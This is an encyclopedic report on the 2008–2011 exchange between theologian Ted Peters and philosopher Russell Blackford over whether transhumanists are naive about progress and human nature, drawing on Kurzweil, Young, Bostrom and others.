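# Ted Peters' "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future" and the replies to it

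## How the exchange came about

"Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future: Will Technological Progress Get Us There?" is an essay by the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters. Transhumanism, or H+, is both the view that people should use technology to extend human capacities well beyond their present limits and the movement that holds this view. The essay appeared in June 2008 in *The Global Spiral*, an online magazine of the Metanexus Institute, a non-profit organisation that promotes research where science meets philosophy and religion. The Australian philosopher Russell Blackford replied in the same magazine in February 2009, and in 2011 Metanexus printed the two pieces as a pair in the book *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics*.

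Peters argues that transhumanists are naive about progress because their picture of human beings leaves out "the human proclivity to turn good into evil". He thinks researchers in genetics and nanotechnology should keep developing enhancing technologies, while watching constantly for ways in which people might turn them to destructive purposes. So he disagrees with transhumanists about what they can reasonably expect from these technologies, but not about whether to develop them.

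Blackford quoted this thesis in full in a 2008 blog post, *Transhumanist theology*. This report quotes Peters' essay as reproduced by Blackford, by the magazine's guest editor, and by reviewers of the book.

### The vocabulary, and where Peters found it

*What is Transhumanism?*, an online introduction to the movement, starts from the premise that the human species is now in "a comparatively early phase" of its development. Transhumanists expect technology to develop it further. Some foresee changes so great that future people would no longer count as human in the present sense, and it would make sense to call them posthuman, as *A Transhuman Future* in The Philosophers' Magazine explains the word.

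Several more specific hopes go with this, and people can hold one without the others. Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing medically so that people live far longer than anyone does now. Its best-known advocate is the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. Mind uploading means transferring a person's mind to a computer, where it might continue after the body dies. Critics, including Peters, often call the hoped-for result cybernetic immortality. Transhumanists disagree about uploading. Blackford is largely sceptical of it, and Michael LaTorra, who also wrote in the movement's defence, argued that consciousness cannot move from place to place as energy or an object can.

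The Singularity is the forecast that matters most for Peters' essay. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge introduced the term into the discussion, using it for a point beyond which our existing models of the world stop working. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, made it famous in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects machine intelligence to surpass human intelligence and transform civilisation at around 2045. The Guardian's *God in the Machine* describes this as the moment when the arc of progress will turn into a vertical line. In 2012 Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google, which gave these ideas a respectability they had lacked when Peters was writing.

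Peters' other main source, Simon Young's *Designer Evolution: A Transhumanist Manifesto* (2006), is far less well known. Young holds that human consciousness was an inevitable product of evolution, and that human beings can and should now replace Darwinian evolution with evolution by design. *Homo sapiens* would give way to a successor that Young names *Homo cyberneticus*, and in the very distant future conscious life would spread until the whole universe was awake. In a later talk, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, Peters pointed out that Young calls transhumanism "a totalized philosophical system" with three divisions. In the 2008 essay Peters took these as metaphysical, psychological and ethical. Young's claim to offer a complete system may have appealed to Peters as a systematic theologian, since most transhumanist writing consists of essays, forecasts and manifestos.

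Blackford thinks Young and Kurzweil were the wrong people for Peters to read. In *Trite Truths About Technology* (2009), the formal reply to Peters, he calls Kurzweil a high-profile "fellow-traveler" of the transhumanist movement and says that Young's book has no general acceptance within it. On this account, the synthesis of the two is Peters' own.

### The two authors

Peters took his doctorate at the University of Chicago and taught at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, California. His fields are ethics and systematic theology, the discipline that sets out Christian doctrine as a connected whole. He co-edits the journal *Theology and Science*. His website lists him as an emeritus research professor at the Union and at two other Berkeley institutions, Pacific Lutheran Theological Seminary and the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences. Peters has spent much of his career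 in conversation with scientists, and he does not write about genetics as an alarmed outsider. By 2020 he was calling himself "a transhumanist sympathizer", though one with "a critical eye", in Peters (2020), a short statement for a website that collects such self-descriptions.

Blackford's background was also unusual. He holds a law degree and two doctorates, one in English literature and one in philosophy, and has written novels and a good deal of science fiction criticism. At the time of his reply he taught part-time at Monash University in Melbourne and was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where transhumanists and others debate enhancement. He was also a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which republished his first response to Peters.

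That made him something of an insider, though a reluctant one. Blackford admits to "considerable ambivalence" about the label "transhumanist", and elsewhere calls it "the t-word". He also tells Peters' readers that he is "an outspoken atheist" and warns that both men have biases.

Blackford deliberately defends only what he calls the essential idea of transhumanism, which is that it is good, within limits still to be worked out, to use new technologies to strengthen people's bodies and minds and improve other human traits. This idea includes no claims about 2045, uploading or the destiny of the universe. Peters was criticising a whole worldview, so a good part of what he says about Kurzweil and Young could be correct without refuting Blackford's narrower proposition.

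### From a workshop to a book

Peters' essay came out of an academic project on transhumanism. Arizona State University received a grant from Metanexus in 2006 to examine the challenges of transhumanism, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at the university, ran the project for three years. She describes it in *Engaging Transhumanism*, her introduction to the June 2008 issue.

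The seminar spent its first year on evolutionary psychology. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two of the field's founders, argued there that human nature is largely fixed, because a long evolutionary process built the mind to perform particular functions, and that transhumanists are wrong to think it malleable. Their secular argument distantly resembles Peters' complaint, but his depends on human nature being inclined to evil, which doesn't follow from its being hard to change. The seminar then agreed to study transhumanism as a social movement and the forces behind it. The second year's lectures covered the cultural side of accelerating technology, including what designing "better" human beings could mean.

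On 24 and 25 April 2008, five scholars gave papers at a workshop at the university. They were Don Ihde, a philosopher of technology; Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a philosopher and cultural critic with a background in cognitive science; Katherine Hayles, a literary critic; Andrew Pickering, a philosopher and sociologist of science; and Ted Peters, a theologian. Nobody on the programme spoke for the transhumanist movement. The five papers were published with an introduction by Tirosh-Samuelson as the June issue of *The Global Spiral*.

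Tirosh-Samuelson reports that the contributors agreed that transhumanism deserved "serious examination rather than cursory dismissal". She thought transhumanists had answered their opponents with ridicule and with clever arguments of little substance. These opponents included Francis Fukuyama, the political theorist who had called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. She also doubted that transhumanism was a significant social movement, and thought the cultural forces that had produced it were the better reason to study it.

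Blackford read the issue as an attack and reviewed its contributions one by one on his blog between 27 June and 3 July 2008. *Hayles shadow-boxes with transhumanism* (2008) is fairly friendly, while the post on Dupuy is scathing. He left Peters until last and, despite what he called his own "rather anti-religious bias", judged the essay the best of the six. He found its thesis clear and agreed with the half that recommends going ahead watchfully. He concluded, as he would again in 2009, that a transhumanist could hold Peters' general position, so it "can't be a critique of the transhumanist movement". This inference is too quick, because members of a movement can make sound criticisms of its prevailing assumptions. But Blackford had a point about Peters' choice of target, since Peters had written about transhumanist assumptions in general instead of naming the people who held them.

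The movement replied collectively in February 2009, in a second special issue titled "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics". The guest editor, Natasha Vita-More, a designer and artist who had been writing on the subject since the early 1980s, brought together ten authors. In her *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"*, she remarks that many of transhumanism's pioneers are still alive, so a researcher with a question could simply email or phone them. She calls it "a curiosity" that the critics had not done this. She also objects to their history of the movement. Tirosh-Samuelson had begun with the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 book. Vita-More argues that this hides the movement's real origins in the late 1980s and early 1990s, above all in a 1990 essay by the philosopher Max More.

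Her complaint about contact applies more strongly to some of the critics than to others. Pickering had openly admitted to not knowing the transhumanist literature, as Eva Žáčková notes in a review of the book for a Czech journal. Peters had at least worked through published books, and scholars do not normally have to contact authors before criticising their published work. However, he might have learned from a few emails how little standing Young's manifesto had among the people it was supposed to represent.

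Not all ten contributions were strictly replies. Blackford, More and LaTorra each responded to a particular critic. Nick Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" first appeared in 2005 as an answer to opponents such as Fukuyama, and de Grey's contribution was a short statement of principle about research on ageing.

Metanexus then turned the material into a book, edited by Gregory Hansell and William Grassie. In their introduction, *Humans Plus or Minus*, they recall that the first essays "went viral" and that a number of transhumanists thought the critics had misrepresented them. The book has sixteen essays in four parts, including all five workshop papers and nine of the ten contributions from February 2009. It leaves out Amara Graps's article on assisted reproduction.

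| Part | Essays, in order | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| A Critical Historical Perspective on Transhumanism | Tirosh-Samuelson | 19–52 |
| Proponents of Transhumanism | Bostrom, de Grey, Vita-More, Marsen, Walker, Rothblatt | 55–119 |
| Point-Counterpoint | Ihde, answered by More | 123–146 |
| | Peters (147–175), answered by Blackford (176–188) | 147–188 |
| | Pickering, answered by LaTorra | 189–211 |
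| Critical Perspectives on Transhumanism | Hayles, Dupuy, Grassie | 215–269 |

Online, the critics' essays had appeared first and the advocates had replied eight months later. Hansell and Grassie deliberately reversed part of this order in the book, placing six advocates after the historical chapter and before any of the workshop critics. They kept the original sequence only in the point-counterpoint part, where the critic opens each of the three pairs and the transhumanist side closes it. Peters, whose essay is more than twice as long as Blackford's, therefore has no rejoinder. The volume as a whole, however, ends with three critical essays, the last of them Grassie's own attack on Kurzweil's forecasts. The editors say that the collection offers "no final resolution", and they hope it will "humanize the transhumanists and transform the humanists" among its readers.

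In each of the three pairs, the defender thought that the critic had taken a part of transhumanism for the whole, though the critics were quite different. Ihde accuses transhumanists of worshipping four idols, among them paradise and prediction. More's reply, *True Transhumanism*, begins by noting that Ihde names only Hans Moravec, Marvin Minsky and Kurzweil while plainly commenting on transhumanist thought at large. Pickering identifies transhumanism with the pursuit of immortality by uploading, and LaTorra objects that this reduces the movement to one disputed project. Blackford's protest about Kurzweil and Young is of the same kind.

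Reviewers treated the three disputes differently. Žáčková sides with LaTorra against Pickering, but she doesn't judge between Peters and Blackford, reporting only that Peters charges the movement with naivety and Blackford defends it as a legitimate position. In his Polish review of the book, *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?* ("The most dangerous idea in the world?", 2015), Kamil Szymański considers it a great merit of Peters' essay that it brought religion into the debate at all. He then reports Blackford's opinion that technological development does not need religion, and moves on to the next pair.

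## Whether transhumanism depends on a belief in progress

Peters can call transhumanists naive about progress only if they believe in it. He bases his view that they do on a theological argument about where they expect the future to come from, and on the writings of Kurzweil and Young. Blackford replies that the theological argument fails and that Kurzweil and Young speak only for themselves.

### Futurum and adventus

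The theological argument depends on a distinction between two Latin words for the future, futurum and adventus. Peters restated their meaning in *H+ 2*, a post of 12 October 2022 for the religion website Patheos. Futurum "is commonly known as progress", and people make it "out of resources drawn from the past". Adventus, Latin for "arrival", is "that dimension of the future that only God can create". A drug that slowed ageing would belong to futurum, while the resurrection of the dead belongs to adventus, and Peters thinks no technology can bring it about.

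Peters holds that God's future overlaps with ours rather than following it. On his view, God is already at work at every moment, freeing people from "the deterministic grip of past causes" so that they can create. Human inventions are therefore futurum, but he thinks people could invent nothing if God did not keep the future open.

A conference paper for the Evangelical Theological Society traces Peters' pair of terms to the German theologian Jürgen Moltmann, writing in 1964. According to the paper, Moltmann used futurum for a future that depends entirely on causes already present, so that "nothing fundamentally new can occur". This definition does not require improvement, so a slow decline would also be futurum. The paper also groups ecological thinkers with transhumanists because both expect a future that grows wholly out of the present, although ecological thinkers are not known for assuming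 that things will get better.

### The argument, and how much of it is Peters'

In *Trite Truths About Technology*, Blackford reconstructs Peters' reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Transhumanists expect the future to come by futurum and not by adventus.
2. Nobody can rely on futurum without first accepting a doctrine of progress, the belief that history, evolution or technology moves towards the better by necessity or something close to it.
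3. Such a doctrine is naive.
4. So transhumanists are naive when they rely on it.

This summary of the argument comes from Blackford, who opposes Peters. He gives page references for most of what he attributes to Peters, but not for this argument, and he doesn't quote any of its steps.

Peters' own words partly match Blackford's account. Tirosh-Samuelson quotes him as saying that transhumanists assume "progress, understood as betterment over time, is inherent in nature and inherent in culture". She also reports that he contrasted a futurism relying on growth or progress with a Christian one that "anticipates the advent of the new". According to an unsigned line in Metanexus's list of the essays, evidently describing Peters' piece, transhumanists think the direction is set and technology has only to increase the speed. Blackford therefore has the elements of the argument right. But in these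 passages Peters only attributes a belief in progress to transhumanists, while Blackford has him deduce it from their reliance on futurum.

Peters' 2022 definition makes this deduction look easier than it is, because the meaning of futurum changes partway through the argument. If futurum is progress, then anyone who relies on futurum relies on progress. But then Peters cannot show that transhumanists rely on futurum merely by pointing out that they leave God out. He would have to show that they expect improvement, which is what he set out to prove. If futurum means only a future with natural causes, most transhumanists do rely on it, as Blackford grants, but that does not show that they expect improvement.

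A better argument for Peters' view might start from his idea that God keeps the future open. Someone who leaves God out, but still expects beings as unlike us as posthumans, has to explain this novelty by something in nature. One obvious candidate is a built-in drive towards higher things, which Peters accuses Kurzweil of assuming. Another is natural selection, which produced eyes and brains from ancestors that had neither and, on the standard account, wasn't directed towards them.

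### What Kurzweil and Young wrote

Without the deduction, Peters has to rely on what transhumanists have written, and Kurzweil and Young gave him a good deal of material. Kurzweil claims, in his law of accelerating returns, that technology improves ever faster because people use each generation of tools to build the next. He also applies the law to biological evolution, which he treats as an earlier stage of the same process as computer engineering. In Tirosh-Samuelson's summary, Peters objects that Kurzweil conflates two different things and assumes an "entelechy", Aristotle's word for the inner end towards which a thing develops, as an acorn develops towards an oak. Kurzweil's claim is stronger than that, because he presents his outcome as inevitable, whereas an acorn can fail to grow for lack of water.

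Other readers found the same thing in Kurzweil. Michael Zimmerman (2008), in *The Singularity*, compared him to Hegel, since both think that God becomes fully actual only through history. In Kurzweil's version, posthumans complete this process and transform the entire universe. Zimmerman called what happens to *Homo sapiens* in the meantime "a daunting question". Peters also noticed that transhumanists propose a technology to enhance humanity but expect it to leave present humanity "in the evolutionary dust". Even a reader who accepted that the Singularity was inevitable would have to ask whether it was progress for present humans.

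Young is just as emphatic, calling humanity the peak of "evolutionary complexification" on earth, "not a twig on the bush of life". The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had made the image of the twig famous, using it to deny that evolution had been directed toward human beings.

Still, Young's optimism differs somewhat from the kind Peters describes. Young wants conscious design to replace Darwinian evolution because he thinks evolution has left people enslaved to their genes. Someone who believed nature was bound to improve by itself would have little reason to write a manifesto for taking it over. Young trusts human intelligence, now that it exists. That trust may also be naive, but a biologist could not show this by correcting Young's account of evolution.

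### Evolution and its supposed values

Blackford does correct that account. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others in a given environment, and these pass on their genes. Over enough time, this process alone can produce all the diversity of life. He sees no reason to think that the average complexity of organisms is rising, or that later organisms are superior to earlier ones. He allows only that, in a fairly stable environment, later organisms will tend to be more efficiently engineered than earlier ones of a similar kind. Very complex organisms can still appear. Young may therefore be right that the human brain is the most complex product of evolution on earth, and still be wrong that evolution was heading for it.

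Blackford is less convincing on whether Young holds the mistaken view. He accepts for the sake of argument that some transhumanists think evolution has a direction, but adds in a footnote that it isn't apparent to him that Young has made "any such error", meaning an error about both evolution and its bearing on morality. The passages that Tirosh-Samuelson quotes from Young, with page numbers, support Peters on direction. Blackford has the better case on morality, because in Tirosh-Samuelson's account of Young's philosophy, transhumanists dismiss any attempt to draw ethical conclusions from natural facts as "the Naturalistic Fallacy".

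The moral question matters because Peters thinks transhumanists contradict themselves. According to Blackford, Peters says they base their ethics on values implicit in Darwinian evolution but also praise altruism and benevolent community. That praise also puts them at odds with older forms of evolutionary ethics such as Social Darwinism, whose nineteenth-century supporters defended ruthless competition between people as natural.

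Blackford denies that evolution contains any values to borrow. Natural selection may well explain why people favour themselves and their children, and why they sympathise with others, even animals. But he cites Hume's point that anyone who moves from how things are to how they ought to be must explain that step. People can reject an impulse that helped their ancestors reproduce, because they hold other values that they endorse on reflection. Evolved psychology limits what a workable morality can demand, since people are neither perfectly selfless nor indifferent to suffering, but it doesn't determine what they should value. A transhumanist can therefore consistently disagree with the Social Darwinists.

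The contradiction Peters alleges is therefore a problem only for a transhumanist who argues that we ought to carry evolution on because it has been moving towards intelligence. Some transhumanist language can suggest this argument. In *True Transhumanism*, Max More says that transhumanists seek the "continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life". But he wants "life-promoting principles and values" to guide this, and he doesn't claim to find them in nature, whose "design" he calls mindless. Young is a harder case because he does look to evolution for moral support, though he avoids the contradiction by crediting evolution with altruism and love as well as selfishness.

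### Causes, power and benefit

One might still suspect that everyone who works for a posthuman future believes in some sort of progress. The word "progress" conflates three beliefs: that the future will have natural causes, that human technical power will grow, and that this growth will do more good than harm.

If the future has natural causes, a therapy that clears damaged cells from the body and gives people thirty more years of good health could arrive only through laboratory work, clinical trials and money, not by miracle. A person can believe this and still be sure that the therapy will never work. Believing in growing technical power means forecasting that researchers will succeed and that their successors will do better still. Medicine has a good record, but the forecast could be wrong because ageing may prove harder to treat than expected, or a war may end the research. Someone who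 is certain that the therapy will work may still dread it. If only the rich can afford it, or if dictators use it to stay in office for another thirty years, the world could be worse off even though the therapy works.

Blackford argues that people can assume the future derives causally from the present and still worry that it will be "unpleasant or even dystopian". Drawing on the literary critic Robert Scholes, he says that people before the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries probably could not have imagined a society radically different from their own, and that it became apparent only in the nineteenth century that irreversible technological change was transforming societies. People came to expect change because they saw it happening, which required no theory that all change is for the better. Blackford is more skeptical of adventus, because many mythologies have supernatural beings who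 overturn the world, but no one has ever observed such a thing. Peters would hardly accept that, since he takes the Easter resurrection as the model of God's new creation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the reverse dependence, in which every account of progress rests on some theory of how history develops. Such a theory need not claim that things improve. Kurzweil needs a theory of history to support his optimism. Someone who merely expects natural causes to keep operating has not yet adopted a theory of history or an account of progress.

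Transhumanism does depend on a modest belief in progress, a point in Peters' favour that Blackford passes over. Its essential idea is that enhancement is desirable, and nobody can sensibly recommend developing an enhancement without judging that, given reasonable precautions, it will probably do more good than harm. But Peters makes the same judgement when he tells researchers to go ahead with enhancing technologies and to keep watch, so if this belief is naive, he is naive too. He and the transhumanists can only disagree about how confident to be.

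### Whether Peters attacked a composite

Blackford's other defence, which doesn't depend on the logic of futurum, concerns how critics argue. He thinks they can legitimately challenge transhumanism's essential idea or judge specific transhumanist positions on their individual merits. He objects when they combine a few authors' views into one, attack that, and claim to have discredited transhumanism itself. He thinks Peters did this, perhaps because Peters mistook a diverse movement for a system of dogma.

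Some support comes from More. He says that Kurzweil, one of Peters' two main examples of a transhumanist, "definitely resists the label". In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, on the website of the organisation Humanity+, More also writes that transhumanism "does not intrinsically commend specific technologies", and he counts the design of organisations and economies as technology. A philosophy this broad can hardly depend on the Singularity.

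But Blackford concedes that Peters' synthesis may reflect the views of "some, perhaps even many, transhumanists", and in his first response to Peters he had already said that the charge of naivety about progress "may well be true of some". The essential idea is also very easy to defend. It applies only "within certain limits that require investigation", so a defender can treat almost any objection as one more limit, and Peters seems to accept the idea himself. Critics of transhumanism would have almost nothing left to object to if they had to refute the essential idea.

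### Progress as transhumanists describe it

Neither man gives figures for how many transhumanists believe progress is assured. The best evidence comes from people inside the movement, and it is mixed.

More's Principles of Extropy, which he calls the first systematic formulation of transhumanist philosophy, include "Perpetual Progress". In his reply to Ihde, More explains the phrase, which sounds just like the doctrine Peters attacks, as an aim: transhumanists "seek continual improvement in ourselves, our cultures, and our environments". To replace utopia, he coined "extropia" for a goal that always stays distant. He calls the outlook meliorist, meaning that people can improve the world by their efforts, which is different from saying that the world will improve.

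More's account of forecasting fits this. He wants people to prepare for several possible futures, using scenario planning when there are a few distinct outcomes and resilient strategies when the range is unbounded. These methods would be of little use to someone who thought the outcome was fixed. He even complains that transhumanists now write too much about risk. He concedes, however, that some believers in the Singularity may be prone to a kind of magical thinking, in which superhuman intelligence transforms the world almost at once.

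More wrote the principles he was defending, so he would be expected to show the movement at its most careful. James Hughes (2010) was less protective, although Tirosh-Samuelson had listed one of his books among the best examples of transhumanist polemic. In March 2010, in a series on the problems of transhumanism, he described transhumanists as "torn" between an "Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress" and their knowledge that each new technology may bring as many risks as benefits. He treated this faith as a descendant of the belief that history must end in the Kingdom of Heaven. Hughes argued that science supports only uncertainty, that humanity may regress or destroy itself, and that people can reasonably doubt whether there has been any progress so far.

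Hughes agrees with Blackford that transhumanists know about the risks, and with Peters that they still have faith in progress. A reply in The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, argues that transhumanists cannot say what the good is without turning to the humanities, especially literature and the arts. Until they do, it is unclear what they expect progress towards.

Philippe Verdoux criticised the idea of progress directly in a paper in Blackford's own *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a short account of that paper, he calls progress "a kind of default background assumption" in the transhumanist picture of human evolution. He means a bold, absolute progress that cosmic laws may govern, and gives Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns as an example. He makes three arguments against it but still defends the transhumanist project,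 arguing that people can weigh the risks and benefits of each intervention. If Verdoux reads the movement correctly, Peters was right that the assumption is widespread. But Verdoux's position shows that a person can drop it and still support enhancement.

A defender of Peters could answer that disowning such an assumption does not get rid of it. The Ethos Institute, a Christian body in Singapore, argues this in *the transhumanist dream* (2024), drawing on the theologian Michael Burdett, who regards such stories as myths that believers cannot simply give up. This argument might explain why Hughes found his colleagues torn. It also makes the charge very hard to refute, because if More's and Verdoux's disclaimers are not evidence against it, it is difficult to see what a transhumanist could write that would be.

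In 2008, Peters wrote that transhumanist assumptions about evolution and progress "are naive". A year later, in the abstract of a talk for Metanexus's 2009 conference, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist Vision*, he wrote that they "tend to be naive". He may have seen that he had overstated the matter, or he may only have changed the wording. Hughes and Verdoux could probably have agreed with the milder version, and Peters can defend it without any argument from futurum.

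## Whether human nature makes the belief in progress naive

Peters also calls transhumanists naive because he thinks they lack a realistic anthropology, which in theology means an account of what human beings are like, including their moral condition. He says people have a "proclivity to turn good into evil", and he expects them to do this with enhancing technologies too. This objection does not depend on futurum and adventus. If he is right about people, even a transhumanist who doesn't believe in a law of progress may expect too much from enhancement.

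### What Peters means by sin

Peters holds that some people destroy for the sake of destroying. He writes, in a passage that Blackford quotes in his reply for Metanexus, that "something at work in the human mind" leads to "brute and unmitigated destruction". His example is the computer virus, which programmers create "with one sole purpose, namely, to destroy". This is not a very good example, because plenty of virus writers, like ordinary thieves, want money, and they get it by stealing bank details or by locking files and demanding a ransom.

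Peters also thinks it inevitable that individuals and corporations will use new technologies in their own interest. Such self-interest is far more common than malice. A company with a successful memory drug might hide the side effects without wishing to harm its customers.

According to Szymański, Peters argues that people mainly pursue selfish ends, by any means they have. On this view, the achievements of transhumanism would very probably become tools of tyranny and give posthumans power over humans.

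Finally, Peters thinks that people cannot cure this condition themselves. He follows a Christian tradition that stresses "the sinful condition in which human beings find themselves" and warns against overestimating what they can achieve in history without God's grace. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), he compares transhumanists with the Gnostics of antiquity, who thought that people's trouble was ignorance and that knowledge would save them. Christians answered that people who know what is right can still choose evil. "The human problem is in the will, not the mind", Peters writes, and only grace can transform the will. Greater intelligence may even make matters worse by giving people better means of exploitation and violence. In his 2020 statement, Peters feared that sin might steer technology "toward wanton destruction" long before any utopia could arrive.

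Sin in this sense is a lasting condition that everyone shares, including people who have never hurt anyone. This makes Peters' view harder to test than it appears, because counting criminals or virus writers could neither confirm nor refute it.

### The six trite truths

Blackford answers the charge of naivety with six commonplaces that he cannot imagine anyone disputing. In shortened form they are:

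1. Technological advances involve compromises and trade-offs.
2. They come about in unexpected ways, and people find unexpected uses for them.
3. Implants and prostheses have drawbacks as well as advantages. They wear out, and their users often find them imperfect and obtrusive.
4. Predictions about future technologies, and about how societies will take them up, are unreliable.
5. People will sometimes use future technologies out of spite or malevolence, and will typically use them out of self-interest.
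6. Science fiction is one resource, among others, for thinking about the future.

In the first four, Blackford summarizes Ihde's essay, and the sixth resembles a point in Hayles's. Only the fifth answers Peters. Blackford offers all six as rules of thumb from experience and calls them "trite truths". He thinks that if transhumanist manifestos omit them, it is most likely because they go without saying.

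Accepting the fifth truth means conceding a good deal to Peters, since it includes both the spite and the self-interest. But "sometimes" doesn't specify how often people will misuse a technology or how much damage they will do each time, so Peters and an optimistic transhumanist could both accept the sentence and still expect very different futures. People can also know a commonplace and fail to plan for it. Most people who have a kitchen rebuilt, for example, know that building work runs late but don't allow for the delay.

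The six truths also do not cover tyranny, and Blackford's reply does not discuss it. Bostrom's essay on posthuman dignity, another chapter of the book, comes closer to the subject. According to Žáčková, it responds to the fear that the world will divide into two hostile camps, humanity and a new posthuman species.

### Whether the malicious are too few to matter

Blackford's main objection is that Peters judges humanity by a destructive minority. He points out that most computer users write no viruses and regard the people who do as "anti-social pests". Far more dangerous people exist, but they too are few. If Peters means that human beings are always or typically destructive, Blackford argues, then "he is just wrong", and his own view of human nature is the unrealistic one because it overlooks people's strong tendency towards sympathy, cooperation and compromise.

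Blackford treats self-interest as a separate matter and denies that acting on it is sinful in itself. He thinks largely self-interested people can cooperate to everyone's benefit if they keep within moral limits. For him, the important questions are whether societies can set fair limits and whether "most people will abide by them most of the time", and he sees no need for pessimism about either. If people were sinful enough to justify pessimism, he says, "human society would be impossible".

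This last argument works against someone who thinks people are wholly wicked, but Peters doesn't have to think that. People can turn good into evil only if there is some good to start with, and they can have a proclivity to do so even if they usually resist it.

Peters would have done better to write about war than about viruses. In the 2019 paper he recalls how the "technologized destruction of two world wars" affected Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian from whom he takes much of his realism. Those wars required millions of soldiers, engineers and factory workers, not just a small band of malicious people. Many of them took part out of loyalty to their families and countries, and they cooperated extremely well. Blackford counts sympathy and cooperation as evidence against Peters, but people can also draw on both to destroy.

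### What transhumanists have written about malice

Blackford says that transhumanists are well aware of the dangers and often put much of their energy into identifying them. His only evidence is a footnote citing Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), but it is good evidence. The paper came out six years before Peters' essay, and Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, was not a marginal figure in the movement.

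Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He lists sudden disasters that could cause extinction, ranked roughly by probability, though he offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, ahead of nuclear war. A malicious person might release self-replicating robots the size of bacteria, which could eat or poison the living world. Bostrom thinks such robots would be easier to build than a defence against them. Governments would also find the technology hard to control, because it needs neither rare isotopes nor large factories. Accidents with the same robots come only sixth, since engineers could take precautions, such as making the robots depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild.

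Bostrom puts a doomsday virus made by a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" in fifth place. He mentions Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published the work in the open literature.

Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, had put human malice at the top of his list, so Peters' thesis is false of him. It may still describe the prevailing mood among transhumanists. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) credits them with prompting most of the literature on existential risk, yet finds that the utopian outlook seems to be more common among them. Simon Young told him that "a pessimistic Transhumanist is a contradiction in terms". Kurzweil is harder to classify, because he describes the benefits and dangers of new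 technology as "deeply intertwined" and wants people to give up some narrowly chosen lines of research.

Verdoux also collects estimates of how likely humanity is to destroy itself. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30 per cent, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave intelligent life a 50 per cent chance of surviving this century. Bostrom put the chance of self-annihilation within a hundred years at no less than 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, but someone who thinks the risk is that high is not assuming that progress is guaranteed.

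Bostrom and Peters still disagree about what would count as failure. One of Bostrom's four kinds of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but humanity never becomes posthuman. He studies human malice partly because it could prevent humanity from becoming posthuman, while Peters doubts that becoming posthuman would rid anyone of malice.

### One person in a billion

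The kind of danger Bostrom describes does not require many malicious people, which is a problem for Blackford's reply about minorities. Suppose, for illustration, that only one person in a billion would destroy civilisation if they could. In a world of eight billion, that is eight people. If each of them has a rifle and kills a hundred others, 800 people die but civilisation survives.

Now suppose that each of the eight has, in any given year, one chance in a thousand of obtaining a weapon that could end civilisation and using it successfully. Assume also that these chances are independent, and that the number of such people stays at eight. The probability of at least one catastrophe within a hundred years is then

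1 − (1 − 0.001)^(8 × 100) ≈ 0.55

which is slightly better than even, although the risk in any single year is below one per cent. Good defences could make the true figure far lower. But in this example 99.9999999 per cent of people behave well, which is more than Blackford hoped for, and civilisation still probably ends within the century.

Bostrom later made the same point without the arithmetic. In an article that Mind Matters (2021) quotes, he and Matthew van der Merwe call the fraction of people who will choose even the most destructive action "the apocalyptic residual", whether they act because of hatred, revenge, delusion or an extortion plot. They conclude that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is "virtually certain" to devastate civilisation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives the example of do-it-yourself biology kits that would let anybody with basic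 training kill millions.

The calculation supports Peters' warning, but not his account of human nature in general. The result depends on eight bad people and would be the same if everyone else were a saint. It also depends as much on the tools as on the people. Governments would not need a theory of sin to control access to dangerous pathogens, for example, and if such measures cut each person's yearly chance to one in ten thousand, the probability over the century would fall to about 8 per cent.

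Some people who might destroy the world do not fit Peters' account of the will. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) considers negative utilitarians, who believe that morality aims only at minimising suffering. As the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958, this view seems to call for destroying humanity, since people who don't exist cannot suffer. Anyone who acted on it would literally turn good into evil, but out of compassion and bad reasoning. Peters says in his 2019 paper that more love brings more compassion and peace, whatever the level of intelligence. He could deny that the negative utilitarian's compassion is love, but he would then have to explain what it lacks other than good judgement.

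Peters' wider claim matters in practice for choosing who guards a dangerous technology. Most people could keep watch over a malicious few, but if everyone shares the proclivity, someone must also watch the officials and scientists who control access to the technology. Bostrom's own discussion of nanotechnology gives this some support. He reports an argument that two rival states could each have strong reasons to build up weapons and strike first, even if neither government wanted to end the world.

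### Walker's case for replacing ourselves

Mark Walker, a philosopher who wrote for both the 2009 issue and the book, is nearly as pessimistic about unaltered human beings as Peters is. First Things' *Saving Humanity, One Chip at a Time?* quotes a passage from his "Ship of Fools" in which he admits that creating posthumans may be a very dangerous experiment. He thinks not trying is more dangerous, because a future with only humans will probably end in extinction.

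He worries most about biohacking, or amateur genetic engineering beyond official control. According to Žáčková, he proposes a law that technology grows geometrically while social policy grows only arithmetically. If both went from 2 to 4, technology would then reach 8 and 16, while policy would reach 6 and 8.

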